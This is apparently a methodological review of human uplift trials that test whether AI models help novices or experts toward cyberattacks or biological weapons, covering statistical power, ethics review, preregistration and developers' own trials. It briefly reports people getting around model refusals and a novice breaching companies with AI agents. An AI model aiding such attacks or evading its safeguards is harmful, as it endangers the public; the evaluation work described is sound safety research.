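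If an agent succeeds this reliably from a one-line instruction, a large trial of people using it for the same task would mostly confirm the agent's score. A developer shouldn't wait months for that trial before strengthening safeguards. A human trial is more useful when success depends on things the automated test leaves out, such as choosing a target, getting past refusals or responding to a defender. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that users testing cyber-capable models in real environments found that using the models might still require considerable human expertise.

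Whether novices can operate an agent is also an open question. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code could solve RAND's challenges, but the researchers ran Claude Code themselves. *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* (Fadilpašić, 2026) makes their conclusion more plausible by describing an inexperienced attacker who breached 14 companies with AI agents, though a single case, like a single alarming transcript, can't measure uplift.

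A fairly inexpensive trial could test whether novices can use an AI agent to carry out a cyberattack. Researchers would give each novice a computer without the agent installed, a goal on an isolated network and a few hours. To see where novices fail, they would record whether each person installs the agent, gives it a workable instruction and gets it working again when it stalls. Even a small trial could detect a large effect if almost nobody in a comparison group with standard tools can finish.

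## Sample size and the smallest effect a trial can detect

The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true effect that a trial has a good chance, usually 80% or 90%, of detecting. Researchers can choose an effect and work out how many people they need, or start with the number they can afford to recruit and work out the smallest effect they could detect.

### From two success rates to a sample size

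Suppose a trial has n people in each group, and the true success rates are p₀ in the internet group and p₁ in the AI group. The formula follows in four steps:

1. Chance makes the measured gap between the groups vary from one trial to the next. The typical size of this variation, the standard error, is √([p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] ÷ n).
2. To be statistically significant, the measured gap must be at least *a* standard errors above zero. For a one-sided 5% test, which looks only for a benefit from AI, *a* is 1.645. For a two-sided test, it is 1.96.
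3. Measured gaps fall above and below the true gap about equally often, so if the true gap were exactly *a* standard errors, a trial would detect it only half the time. The true gap must be larger by another *b* standard errors, where *b* is 0.84 for 80% power and 1.28 for 90%.
4. The true gap, p₁ − p₀, must therefore equal (a + b) standard errors. Solving for n gives:

n per group = (a + b)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] ÷ (p₁ − p₀)²

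For the 2025 laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks, figures they built from pilot estimates for each task. They chose a one-sided 5% test and 90% power, so (a + b)² is 8.56:

n = 8.56 × (0.153 + 0.241) ÷ 0.216² ≈ 72 per group

A common variant of the formula, which uses the average of the two rates to set the significance threshold, gives 75, which matches the trial's plan.

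### What drives the number

The effect size matters most because the formula squares it, so detecting half the effect takes about four times as many people. If Hong and colleagues had expected a gap half as large, 10.8 points, they would have needed about 265 people per group. This makes it risky to plan around an earlier study's result. Kelly and colleagues report that when social and behavioral scientists repeat a study, the effect is typically less than half the original size.

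The starting rate matters nearly as much. With the same test and power, detecting a doubling from 20% to 40% takes about 86 people per group. Detecting a doubling from 5% to 10% takes about 470, and detecting one from 1% to 2% takes more than 2,500. Misuse studies often set tasks that few people can finish, so they tend to need samples near the upper end of this range.

Stricter error rates also cost people. For the laboratory trial's expected success rates, the formula gives:

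| Test | Power | (a + b)² | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided 5% | 80% | 6.18 | 52 |
| One-sided 5% | 90% | 8.56 | 72 |
| Two-sided 5% | 80% | 7.85 | 66 |
| Two-sided 5% | 90% | 10.51 | 89 |
| Two-sided 0.5% | 90% | 16.72 | 141 |

The effect of dropout on the required sample size depends on how the analysts treat it. If 16% of people leave and the analysts have no outcome for them, the trial needs 72 ÷ 0.84, or about 86 people per group. If the analysts count those people as failures, both success rates and the gap between them fall, which raises the requirement to about 93 per group. Hong and colleagues aimed for 160 people in total to allow for dropout and enrolled 153, of whom 25 (16%) left early or missed too many sessions.

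### Why the laboratory trial was too small

Only 6.6% of the internet group completed the core tasks, about a third of the expected rate. Doubling the odds of success would raise that to 12.4%. By the formula, detecting this increase with the same test and power would take about 436 people per group, nearly six times as many as the trial had. At the average cost per participant calculated from METR's figures, 872 people would cost almost $11 million, although some costs, such as designing the tasks, would not grow with the number of people.

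Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds and 73% to detect a tripling. These figures are close to what the formula above gives, but they are probably too high because the final analysis used Fisher's exact test, which is more conservative when successes are rare. An exact calculation gives that test about 23% power to detect a doubling.

With five successes in the internet group, the AI group would have needed 13 for a significant result, or 2.6 times the internet group's rate. If AI had doubled the odds of success, the AI group would have had between 9 and 10 successes on average. A trial this small can therefore detect a moderate effect only when chance exaggerates it, so its significant results tend to be overestimates.

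Better guesses about the starting rate would have helped only partly. In a companion survey, experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) predicted success rates of 12% and 27%. A trial planned around those rates would have needed about 115 people per group, still far short of 436.

Whether 436 is the right target depends on how small an effect would matter. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the trial with twice the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Detecting a fivefold rise from 6.6% takes about 35 people per group. The laboratory trial was large enough to detect an effect of that size, but much too small to detect a doubling of the odds.

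### Very small studies

When the outcome is a score instead of a pass or fail, researchers can express the minimum detectable effect in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores vary. For groups of n₀ and n₁, it is (a + b) × √(1/n₀ + 1/n₁). RAND's 2024 exercise had four internet teams and 11 teams with AI. A two-sided 5% test with 80% power could detect only:

2.80 × √(1/4 + 1/11) ≈ 1.6 standard deviations

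Correcting for having estimated the spread of scores from so few teams raises this figure to nearly 1.8. Splitting the same 15 teams almost evenly would have lowered the uncorrected figure to about 1.45, so the shortage of internet teams reduced the trial's ability to detect an effect.

Mouton and colleagues put the detectable difference at about 1.0 point for the main comparison, which used only eight of the AI teams. Their published scores imply that 1.0 point is the smallest *measured* difference that would have been statistically significant. If the true difference were 1.0 point, a study like this would miss it about half the time. The true difference would have to be about 1.4 points for the study to have 80% power.

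They also estimate that detecting the 0.22-point difference they observed would take a sample ten times as large. This looks too low, because the detectable difference shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so ten times as many teams would reduce it only to about a third. Based on the published scores, an 80% chance of detecting 0.22 points would take roughly 34 times as many teams, or about 400.

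Seeing no successes is also weaker evidence of a low success rate than it seems. Suppose 30 people try a task and all fail. If the true success rate were 10%, the chance of 30 failures would be 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. Rates much above 10% are implausible, but anything below that remains possible. When all n participants fail, the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval is approximately 3 ÷ n, which gives 10% for 30 people and 1% for 300. To rule out a success rate of 1 in 1,000, researchers would need to see about 3,000 people all fail.

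The same arithmetic applies to studies that mainly describe how people use AI. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* gives no fixed sample size for such studies, but notes that larger ones are more likely to capture important interactions between people and AI. That study had five people in its AI group. A problem that affects 10% of AI users has a 41% chance of appearing at least once in a group of five, and a 96% chance in a group of 30.

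### Ways to gain precision

A pilot can prevent a badly wrong guess about the starting rate, but a small one leaves a lot of uncertainty. If 4 of 20 pilot participants succeed, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 8% to 42%. With the laboratory trial's test and power, detecting a doubling of the odds would take about 370 people per group at the bottom of that range and 140 at the top. Researchers who enroll people in waves can also check the combined success rate of both groups partway through, without looking at the groups separately, and enlarge the trial if the rate is lower than expected.

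A crossover design, in which each person works both with and without AI, needs a quarter as many people as a trial with separate groups if scores on the two matched tasks correlate at 0.5. The main danger is carry-over. Suppose AI raises success by 12 percentage points, and people who use AI first keep 6 of those points when they later work without it. If half the participants go in that order, the average without AI rises by 3 points and the measured uplift falls to 9. Randomizing the order doesn't solve this, because people can't unlearn what they learned from using a model. Each person also does twice as much work, which would have turned the eight-week laboratory trial into a 16-week one.

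Baseline covariates, which are traits measured before assignment, also help account for differences between people. A baseline test that correlates at 0.5 with the final score explains a quarter of the variation in that score (0.5²), so adjusting for it reduces the number of people needed by about a quarter. The test requires little beyond an hour of each participant's time. The reduction is much smaller when the outcome is pass-or-fail and hardly anyone passes.

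*Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) tests the newer idea of using a language model's predictions of outcomes as a covariate. It measures the benefit as an increase in effective sample size. One case study, on predicting which papers would get more citations, cost only $70 but took about 150 hours to run. In an uplift study, the model should be given only information collected before assignment, or adjusting for its predictions could remove part of the estimated effect of AI access.

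Giving each person several tasks averages out luck on any one of them, but with diminishing returns. If scores on different tasks correlate at 0.4, a trial with four tasks per person needs 55% as many people as a trial with one, and a trial with ten needs 46%. Adding more tasks can't bring this below 40%, because the remaining variation is between people. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) found a statistically significant benefit from AI agents with only five participants, who tried to reproduce the results of 20 papers. Five people were too few to investigate whether the benefit varied, for example between research fields.

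### Getting more from each result

Pass-or-fail scoring discards information, and the amount depends on the pass mark. Suppose the quality of participants' work follows a bell curve and AI improves it slightly. If half of them pass, the scoring discards about 36% of the information in the underlying scores. If only 6.6% pass, it discards about 73%, and the trial needs nearly four times as many people as one that uses the underlying scores. Partial scores therefore help most on the hardest tasks. In the laboratory trial, an ordinal analysis, which used the furthest step each person reached, gave a probability of between 81% and 96%, depending on the task, that AI improved progress.

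Recording when people succeed can also give more information than recording only whether they do. For growing cells, comparing success rates gave a one-sided p-value of 0.059, while comparing how soon people succeeded gave 0.012. For the pipetting task, the p-value fell from 0.33 to 0.016. But comparing the average number of days people took on that task gave 0.36. Researchers should choose the time-based analysis in advance so that they can't pick whichever one gives the result they want. They should also check that speed matters in the threat model, because extra precision doesn't make up for measuring something less relevant.

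Researchers can pool results across tasks so that the estimate for one task also draws on data from tasks on which more people succeeded. In the laboratory trial, the measured risk ratio for the core sequence was 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62). A model that pooled all five tasks estimated that ratio at 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35) and the ratio for a "typical" task of this kind at 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62).

The pooled intervals are much narrower, but they depend on the assumption that AI's effects on different tasks are related. That assumption may not hold for growing cells and assembling DNA, since the models gave much better advice on growing cells. Hong and colleagues also chose the pooled analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it is better used to guide the next trial than to replace the main result.

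### One-sided tests and multiple outcomes

A one-sided test suits misuse research fairly well, because a developer mainly wants to know whether AI makes people more capable. In the laboratory trial's plan, it needed about 17 fewer people per group than a two-sided test, but it can't show that AI made people worse. Readers also need to know which test a study used. Among participants with good attendance, the one-sided p-value for growing cells was 0.025, but a two-sided test would have given about 0.05, the customary threshold.

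Testing several outcomes raises the chance of a false alarm. If AI has no effect and a trial tests five unrelated outcomes at the 5% level, the chance of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. The Bonferroni correction keeps this chance to at most 5% by dividing the threshold by the number of tests, so each of the five is tested at the 1% level. This lowers power. For a rise from 5% to 17% with 100 people per group, power falls from about 78% to 57%.

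A trial with lower power is more likely to miss a real danger, and in misuse research a miss can do more harm than a false alarm. The usual corrections don't account for this difference.

Amazon's 2026 study shows how strict rules can add up. To count as material uplift, a result had to pass three hurdles:

- It had to be statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction.
- The improvement had to be at least 10% of the outcome's range.
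- Both of these had to hold for people writing a plan from scratch and for people revising one.

Gupta and colleagues had 49 biological plans written from scratch with AI and 90 without. Without a correction for multiple comparisons, a sample of that size has 80% power to detect a difference of about 0.5 standard deviations. If the correction covered 25 outcomes, the smallest difference detectable with the same power would rise to about 0.7 standard deviations.

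If AI's true effect were exactly 10% of the range, the measured effect would fail to clear the second hurdle about half the time, however many people took part. Having to clear it in both comparisons lowers the chance of passing to between 25% and 50%. The rule would also miss a model that helps people revise plans but not write them. The study suggests this can happen, because in at least one domain the two comparisons showed significant effects in opposite directions.

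The rule still flagged the radiological plans, and Amazon then strengthened its safeguards. Some protection against false alarms was reasonable, given the many outcomes across four kinds of weapon. But a result that fails such a test may still indicate danger.

Hong and colleagues did not correct for multiple outcomes, arguing that each task tested a distinct skill. Testing distinct skills doesn't reduce the number of false positives, but naming a single primary outcome protected the trial's main conclusion from them.

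A sensible compromise is to use a loose threshold for screening and a strict one for confirmation. Researchers would report every outcome with its confidence interval, take precautions when an uncorrected result raises concern, and test those outcomes again in a second trial. For screening, they could use the Benjamini-Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false alarms among flagged results and usually misses fewer real effects than Bonferroni.

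### Minimum detectable effects

The table gives the smallest increase in success, in percentage points, that a trial with two equal groups has an 80% chance of detecting with a two-sided 5% test. For example, with 50 people per group and a starting success rate of 5%, AI would have to raise the rate to 24%. The figures assume no dropout and a single outcome. When groups are small and starting rates are low, an exact test would need an effect a few points larger.

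| People per group | Starting rate 1% | Starting rate 5% | Starting rate 20% | Starting rate 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25.3 | 29.3 | 35.7 | 34.6 |
| 50 | 15.1 | 19.0 | 25.3 | 26.0 |
| 75 | 11.0 | 14.7 | 20.5 | 21.8 |
| 100 | 8.8 | 12.2 | 17.6 | 19.1 |
| 250 | 4.4 | 6.9 | 10.8 | 12.3 |
| 500 | 2.7 | 4.6 | 7.5 | 8.8 |

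## Ethics review, registration and publication

Before researchers pay volunteers to practice steps toward a cyberattack or a biological weapon, someone outside the team should check the plan. An ethics board, called an institutional review board in the US, usually does this first. Its members ask whether the risks to participants are low and justified, whether people can consent freely, whether recruitment is fair and whether the researchers will protect private data.

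Risks to people outside the study mostly fall outside an ethics board's remit. Under the Common Rule, the US federal regulation on research with human participants, boards should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained. This stops them from blocking research because they dislike its political implications. But a board could follow the rule correctly and approve a trial that is safe for its volunteers but teaches them a dangerous skill and ends in a paper explaining how to do it. The guidelines for AI trials that Kelly and colleagues proposed in 2026 have a similar gap. Their ethics guideline covers consent, data use and debriefing, and their list of harms to report includes loss of skill and over-reliance on AI but not danger to the public.

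### Who held which power in the 2025 laboratory trial

Misuse studies need extra reviewers. A biosafety committee checks the materials, the facilities and the safety training. Security advisers judge whether the tasks or the findings could help an attacker. Lawyers check matters such as export controls, which in the US can apply when a researcher shares controlled technical information with a foreign national, even inside the country.

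The laboratory trial had most of these layers, according to Hong and colleagues and the ethics statement from Active Site:

| Who | Role |
|---|---|
| Advarra, a commercial ethics board | Approved the protocol and every amendment |
| Biosafety committee | Also approved the protocol and every amendment |
| Advisory board of ten | Advised on design, assessed the risks of publishing and authorized publication |
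| Funders | Advised on parts of the design, and two of them each had a seat on the advisory board |
| Independent committee of three | Decided, without knowing the groups, who had attended enough sessions for the secondary analysis |
| Staff of six AI companies | Helped with design and operations |

Hong and colleagues state that the funders had no authority over the trial's design or implementation. The advisory board had authority over publication. Two of its ten votes belonged to representatives of Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include all three companies whose models the trial tested. Those two votes couldn't block a paper under majority rule, but they could if the board had to be unanimous, so a report should state the voting rule. The trial was published, but this is only mildly reassuring because AI developers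 had little reason to suppress a finding of no significant uplift.

Kelly and colleagues want researchers to disclose who had the final say over design, analysis and publication, and any support from companies whose products they are testing. Hong and colleagues name the funders, the board members and the company staff who helped. But they declare no competing interests, so readers have to work out the industry's involvement from the funding statement and the acknowledgments.

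### Consent and protection

A consent form that explains how a harmless task relates to a weapon gives that explanation to everyone who applies. But people can't meaningfully agree to a purpose they don't know about, and some would refuse to write an attack plan or help an AI company test its product. A reasonable compromise is to tell all applicants that the study concerns AI misuse, what they will do, who is funding the study and how researchers will monitor them, but leave out the technical link to a weapon. Kelly and colleagues recommend checking that participants have understood the form. The ethics board should approve any deception in advance, and researchers should tell participants the truth afterward.

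The consent form should explain monitoring separately. Software in the laboratory trial recorded which applications, documents and websites people used, and the researchers also collected their conversations with AI models. Over eight weeks, someone may well tell a chatbot something personal, so the form should state who will read these records, how long the researchers will keep them and whether the AI company will get a copy.

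Records from a misuse study can look like evidence of a crime. In the UK, for example, collecting information likely to be useful to a terrorist is an offense unless the person has a reasonable excuse, which can include academic research. Participants should use accounts and devices that belong to the study, because an AI provider might ban or report a personal account. US researchers may be able to get a Certificate of Confidentiality, which protects identifiable research records from most legal demands. Researchers should tell participants beforehand that confidentiality has limits, and what staff will do if someone reveals a real plan to hurt people.

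Employees need extra protection because they may find it hard to turn down their employer. RAND, Meta and Los Alamos ran studies on their own staff. In such studies, managers should not learn who declined or how anyone scored. Distress is more likely in studies that involve role-playing, such as Amazon's, which used fictional attacker profiles. Researchers can describe the role before people sign up, let them stop without giving a reason and offer someone to talk to afterward.

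A large bonus for finishing can keep people in a study they want to leave. Most of the pay should therefore be hourly, and people who leave should keep what they have earned, as they did in the laboratory trial.

Leaving a study is also different from withdrawing data. Two people in the AI group left within 48 hours without using the models, and Hong and colleagues still counted them in the main analysis as not completing the tasks. If people who left could erase their results, the remaining groups might no longer be comparable. The consent form should explain the difference between leaving and withdrawing data.

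### Whether trials train attackers

The strongest ethical objection to these studies is that they teach dangerous skills to strangers. In the laboratory trial, 95 novices learned to grow human cells, and nine completed all three core tasks.

Researchers shouldn't rely on screening applicants for bad intentions to make a dangerous task acceptable. Suppose one applicant in 100,000 wants to cause mass harm, and a background check catches 90% of such people but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Only about one in 1,100 of the people it flags would want to cause mass harm. Screening can still exclude people with a known history of violence.

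Choosing safe tasks is better protection. The laboratory trial used harmless, unrelated materials for each task, which reduces the risk from what participants make, but they still keep the skills they learn. These skills are ordinary, however. US universities award more than 100,000 biology degrees a year, and many of those students learn the same techniques with a teacher's help, so 95 more people who can grow cells barely change the risk.

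When participants plan an attack using a model without safeguards, the plans and the model's answers may be dangerous. Researchers should keep this material on their own systems, restrict who can read it and decide in advance when to destroy it. They should also be careful with feedback, which participants normally appreciate, because telling someone which parts of an attack plan would have failed amounts to teaching them how to plan one.

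### Registration and changes to the plan

Preregistration is a dated public record of a study's hypothesis, outcomes and analysis, made before the results are known. It prevents researchers from testing many outcomes and then presenting the most striking one as the one they had planned to test. A fuller document, the statistical analysis plan, sets out the calculations, including how to handle participants who drop out.

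Plans often have to change once a study meets real participants. Hong and colleagues registered the trial before participants began any activities, and registered the analysis plan after the trial had started but before unblinding, when the analysts learned who was in which group. The main changes were:

| When | Change | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Day 2 | An easier pipetting standard let people move on to later tasks | Few people were passing |
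| Before anyone submitted DNA for assessment | The amount of DNA required fell to a fifth | The supplied kits could not produce more |
| Before unblinding | An exact test replaced the registered approximate one (a z-test) | Too few successes for the approximation |
| After the trial, before unblinding | The number of particles required fell to a fifth | Participants had received too little material, so the new level matched what staff could achieve |

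The DNA change is the most clearly harmless, because there were no results it could favor and the old requirement was physically unrealistic. The pipetting change was also fair to both groups, but it slightly altered what the trial measured. Under the stricter rule, any advantage AI gave in pipetting would have carried over more strongly into the later tasks.

The team changed the particle threshold while blinded, but the change still needs more scrutiny because the threshold was part of the primary outcome. The main results give success rates only for the new threshold. Kelly and colleagues recommend reporting results under both the original and the revised rule, which would let readers see whether the change affected the results.

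The published counts allow a comparison of the two tests. The change made no practical difference to the primary outcome, for which the original test gives a p-value of about 0.64 and the exact test gives 0.76. For growing cells, the original test in its standard form gives about 0.04 and the exact test gives 0.059, so the change moved the result across the customary 0.05 threshold. The stated reason for the change, too few successes, also doesn't apply to a task at which 95 people succeeded. But there is no sign of manipulation, because the team chose the test blind and used it for every task. P-values of 0.04 and 0.059 provide nearly the same strength of evidence.

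A change made under blinding can still bias the result. Even without knowing who was in which group, a team that wanted to find no uplift could set a threshold so high that almost everyone failed. Reviewers should therefore check the reason for a change as well as its date.

Changes made after unblinding can invalidate a result. In the study by Hong and colleagues, the AI group did significantly better at growing cells among participants with good attendance. If the team had seen this and then made it the primary outcome, they could have announced that AI significantly improves novices' laboratory work. The p-value would have been misleading, even though the data were real, because they would have chosen the comparison for its result. Unplanned analyses are still useful if researchers label them as unplanned, as this team did with its model pooling all five tasks.

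Some registries let authors keep an entry private, so a team could file several plans and later reveal only the one that fits its results. Misuse researchers who have good reason to keep a plan private can publish a cryptographic hash of it, a short code calculated from the file. A reviewer who is later shown the plan can recalculate the code and confirm that nothing has changed.

### What a report should contain

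Uplift researchers can borrow two standard guidelines from medicine. SPIRIT covers the protocol written before a trial, and CONSORT covers the report written afterward. *SPIRIT 2025 statement* (Chan, Boutron and colleagues, 2025) updated SPIRIT. Its companion, *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, opens with the statistician Douglas Altman's remark that readers shouldn't have to infer "what was probably done."

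ECRIN's *CONSORT 2025 statement* (2025), a summary from a European clinical research network, describes CONSORT as a 30-item checklist plus a diagram showing the flow of participants through the trial. The full *CONSORT 2025 statement* added seven items and a section on open science, which covers registration, the analysis plan, data sharing, funding and conflicts of interest. Several other items described in the *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* matter especially in uplift trials:

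- How researchers assessed harms. In a misuse study these should include accidents, distress and leaks of dangerous material.
- How they handled missing data, such as results from people who left early.
- What each group actually received. For the AI group, this means the model versions, tools and safeguards, and how much people used them. For the internet group, it includes any use of AI against the rules.

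Authors often don't report registration or changes to the protocol. *Reporting quality of randomized controlled trials* applied the CONSORT 2025 items to 22 trials that a Korean nursing journal published between 2011 and 2024. Three reported their registration and none reported changes to the protocol, though some may have had no changes to report. AI research has similar problems. *Position* (Wei, Paskov and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 115 studies that measured human performance for comparison with AI, and found shortcomings in their methods and documentation.

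The 33 guidelines from Kelly and colleagues cover both design and reporting, and include AI-specific items such as recording model versions and tracking unauthorized use. They also define four levels of openness. At the first, researchers disclose what they did, and at the second they share data, code and materials. At the third, an independent party verifies that everything is there and the code runs, and at the fourth, others reanalyze the data or repeat the study. Checking code is worthwhile because, according to evidence Kelly and colleagues cite, about a quarter of articles contain significant coding errors even in fields that require authors to share data and code.

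The guidelines are new, and nobody has yet tested whether following them produces better studies. A complete report can also describe a weak study. For example, Hong and colleagues say their trial meets the CONSORT 2025 requirements, and the details they report make it easy to see that the trial was too small to detect a moderate effect.

### What to withhold

Full openness can be dangerous in this field. Kelly and colleagues recommend publicly depositing participants' data and AI prompts, but in a misuse study those files could contain working attack plans or effective ways around safeguards. Researchers may also need to withhold graders' comments. Explaining why plans failed helps readers understand a result, as Walsh argued about RAND's exercise, but it could also help an attacker fix the next plan.

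Most of what readers need to judge a study carries little such risk. Sample sizes, eligibility rules, time limits, success counts, dropout and confidence intervals wouldn't help anyone build a weapon. Some developers' reports leave out the time limit, and security can't justify that. Using harmless tasks also allowed the laboratory trial's researchers to publish their methods, analysis plan and code in detail.

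Withholding whole studies can bias the published evidence. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees did not expect to publish three of their 16 studies. Suppose six of 16 hypothetical studies found large uplift, and researchers withheld three of those six. Large uplift would then appear in 3 of the 13 published studies, or 23%, although the share among all 16 was 38%. A public register listing every study, even without its results, would at least show readers that some were missing.

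Researchers have several options between publishing everything and publishing nothing. They can redact the dangerous parts of their methods and state what kind of information they removed. Paskov and colleagues also describe tiered access, in which the public gets a summary and approved readers get more, and advisory boards of scientific and security experts who decide what belongs in each tier. A trusted reviewer could also check the published summary against the complete data. Such confidential verification is more useful than none, though it doesn't quite fit Kelly and colleagues' levels, where verification builds on sharing.

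These arrangements need to be in place before a study produces results. In 2011, a US government advisory board recommended that two papers on altered bird flu viruses leave out key methods. Nobody had a workable system for giving the complete versions to scientists who needed them, and in 2012, after seeing revised manuscripts, the board supported publication.

The same applies to contracts with AI companies. One person interviewed by Paskov and colleagues recommended securing publication rights by contract, though a small team that depends on a company for model access may have little bargaining power. A good contract would give the company a fixed period to request redactions, limit redactions to named kinds of security or proprietary information, and let an independent person settle disputes. It would give the company no control over the conclusions.

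### A checklist for readers

A missing answer doesn't prove that a study is wrong, but problems with the first three points are especially hard to repair afterward.

1. Did the researchers register the primary outcome and the test before the study began, and do they report that result prominently?
2. For each change to the plan, when did they make it, did they already know the groups' results, and what would the original rule have shown?
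3. Does the report account for everyone assigned to each group, including those who left?
4. What exactly could each group use, for how long, and how well did people follow the rules?
5. Does the report give the number of successes in both groups and a confidence interval for the difference?
6. Who scored the results, and did they know which group each came from?
7. Who paid for the study or supplied the models, and could any of them delay, edit or block publication?
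8. What did the researchers withhold, who decided it was dangerous, and has anyone independent seen the full version?
9. Do the conclusions go beyond the people, models and tasks in the study?

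## AI developers' own biological trials

AI developers run biological uplift trials mainly because their safety policies depend on how much a model could help someone cause harm. Under Anthropic's policy, a model needs stronger safeguards once it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a weapon of mass destruction. *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that the company must also strengthen safeguards if it hasn't established that the model is well below that level. An inconclusive trial can therefore be enough to trigger the stronger safeguards.

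While models still did worse than experts on inexpensive biology benchmarks, developers could argue that the models were unlikely to replace expert help. According to METR, OpenAI's o3 model had outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties by early 2025. Developers therefore need other evidence to rule out the risk of misuse.

### OpenAI's study of GPT-4

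OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) was the first detailed public report of a developer's own biological uplift trial. OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. It randomly assigned 25 people from each cohort to use the internet alone and the other 25 to use GPT-4 as well.

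Participants worked alone on five written tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat. Each task involved a different process and agent, so nobody learned a complete route to a weapon. They had up to five hours and typically took about three. An outside expert scored the answers without knowing who had used GPT-4, a second expert confirmed the scores, and an AI grader checked them again.

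On a ten-point scale, GPT-4 raised experts' accuracy by 0.88 points and students' by 0.25. It raised completeness by 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students, although OpenAI notes that people with a chatbot may simply have written more down. GPT-4 did not save time or produce more innovative answers. None of the differences was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for multiple comparisons.

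The expert and student cohorts used different versions of GPT-4, so these figures don't show that experts benefit more than students. The experts had a research version that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students had the standard version and spent time trying to get around its refusals. The students were also more experienced than OpenAI had intended, with a median age of 25.

The scoring rule may have hidden some progress, because participants who missed an early step got no accuracy points for later ones. This is realistic, since a failed first step can stop a whole project. But as Walsh pointed out, someone who made one early mistake could score about as low as someone who found nothing useful.

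### The dispute over "at most a mild uplift"

OpenAI tested five measures on five tasks in two cohorts, or 50 comparisons. If its correction covered all of them, a result needed a p-value below 0.001 to count as significant. With 25 people per group, a test at that threshold has 80% power only if the true difference is at least 1.1 standard deviations, compared with 0.7 for an uncorrected one-sided test. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested nothing else.

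Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, argued that OpenAI should not have used the correction. Researchers need it when they search through many unrelated outcomes, he argued, whereas this study had an obvious main question, which was whether GPT-4 makes people more accurate. His argument is largely convincing, especially since the same people did all five tasks and their scores were probably related. But OpenAI reported no primary outcome chosen in advance. Picking total accuracy after seeing the results would have raised the risk of a false positive, so the footnote is only suggestive evidence of uplift.

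Some of Marcus's other arguments are weaker. On all five tasks, more experts reached a score of 8 with GPT-4 than without it. Marcus compared this to five coin tosses landing the same way, a 1-in-32 chance, but the same people did all five tasks, so the results were not independent. Marcus also highlighted a task on which four of 25 experts reached that score with GPT-4 and one of 25 without it. Chance alone would produce a lead at least that large about 17% of the time.

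OpenAI claimed too much when it said that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift." Saying "at most" requires an upper limit on the effect. If the experts' gain of 0.88 points had only just passed a single one-sided test, its 95% confidence interval would have run from about −0.2 to 1.9 points. OpenAI also admitted that it didn't know how large a gain would be dangerous, so it had little basis for calling any figure mild. The press repeated the claim anyway, and *GPT-4 only makes it slightly easier to create a bioweapon, OpenAI says* (Anders, 2024) presented it as "sort of" good news.

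In the same report, OpenAI warned that missing a danger could do far more harm than raising a false alarm, which is a good argument against the correction it used.

OpenAI then planned to test hands-on work. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2024) announced a joint study with OpenAI of how GPT-4o would help experts carry out a safe laboratory procedure. The pilot Los Alamos published in 2025 instead tested novices using o1.

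### Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4

Anthropic publishes its trial results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic ran one trial with outside participants and another with its own staff. Everyone had 12 hours over two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the AI groups used a version of the model without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

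Outside participants scored 24% on average with the internet alone and 50% with the model. Staff scored 27% and 57%. The AI groups scored about 2.1 times as high as the internet groups, but every plan had at least one critical mistake. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and warned that its next model might well need stronger ones. *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* calls these trials "small experiments," which is useful to know because the system card omits the group sizes.

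The next trial, for Claude Opus 4, gave groups of 8 to 10 outside participants up to two days. Anthropic reported average scores of 25% for the internet group and 63% for the Opus 4 group, a ratio of 2.53. A third group, which used an early version of the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, scored 42%, or 1.7 times the internet group's average. Every participant's plan again contained critical failures.

Anthropic had decided that a ratio of 5 or more would mean significant additional risk and 2.8 or less would keep risk acceptable. Opus 4 was under the lower limit, but Anthropic judged the result too close to rule out the need for stronger safeguards. This was the right reading because the trial was so small. If the "± 13%" given with each score is a standard deviation and each group had nine people, the 95% interval for the ratio runs from roughly 1.8 to 3.6.

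The trial was only part of the case for the safeguards. Biodefense experts had also found that Opus 4 substantially increased risk at some stages, and the model had scored 0.83 on an automated virology task, above Anthropic's 0.80 threshold for concern. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had begun preparing the safeguards before the results came in, while its previous model still didn't need them.

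### Problems with ratio thresholds

A ratio of average scores is a poor trigger for safeguards, partly because it has a ceiling. With the internet group scoring 25%, the ratio could be at most 4, so Opus 4 could never have reached 5. *Claude 4 You* points out that five times 25% is 125%, and quotes a reply conceding that the metric is "a bit weird in the way it caps out."

The ratio is also very sensitive to the internet group's score. If that group had scored 20%, the same 63% with Opus 4 would have given a ratio of 3.15, above the acceptable limit, whereas a score of 30% would have given 2.1. Chance could easily cause a shift of that size because the group had fewer than a dozen people.

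Changing the grading rubric can also change the ratio. When Deloitte updated its rubric, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ratio fell from about 2.1 to 1.53. Opus 4's ratio of 2.53 should therefore be compared with 1.53, which makes the apparent improvement between the models larger than the original system cards suggest.

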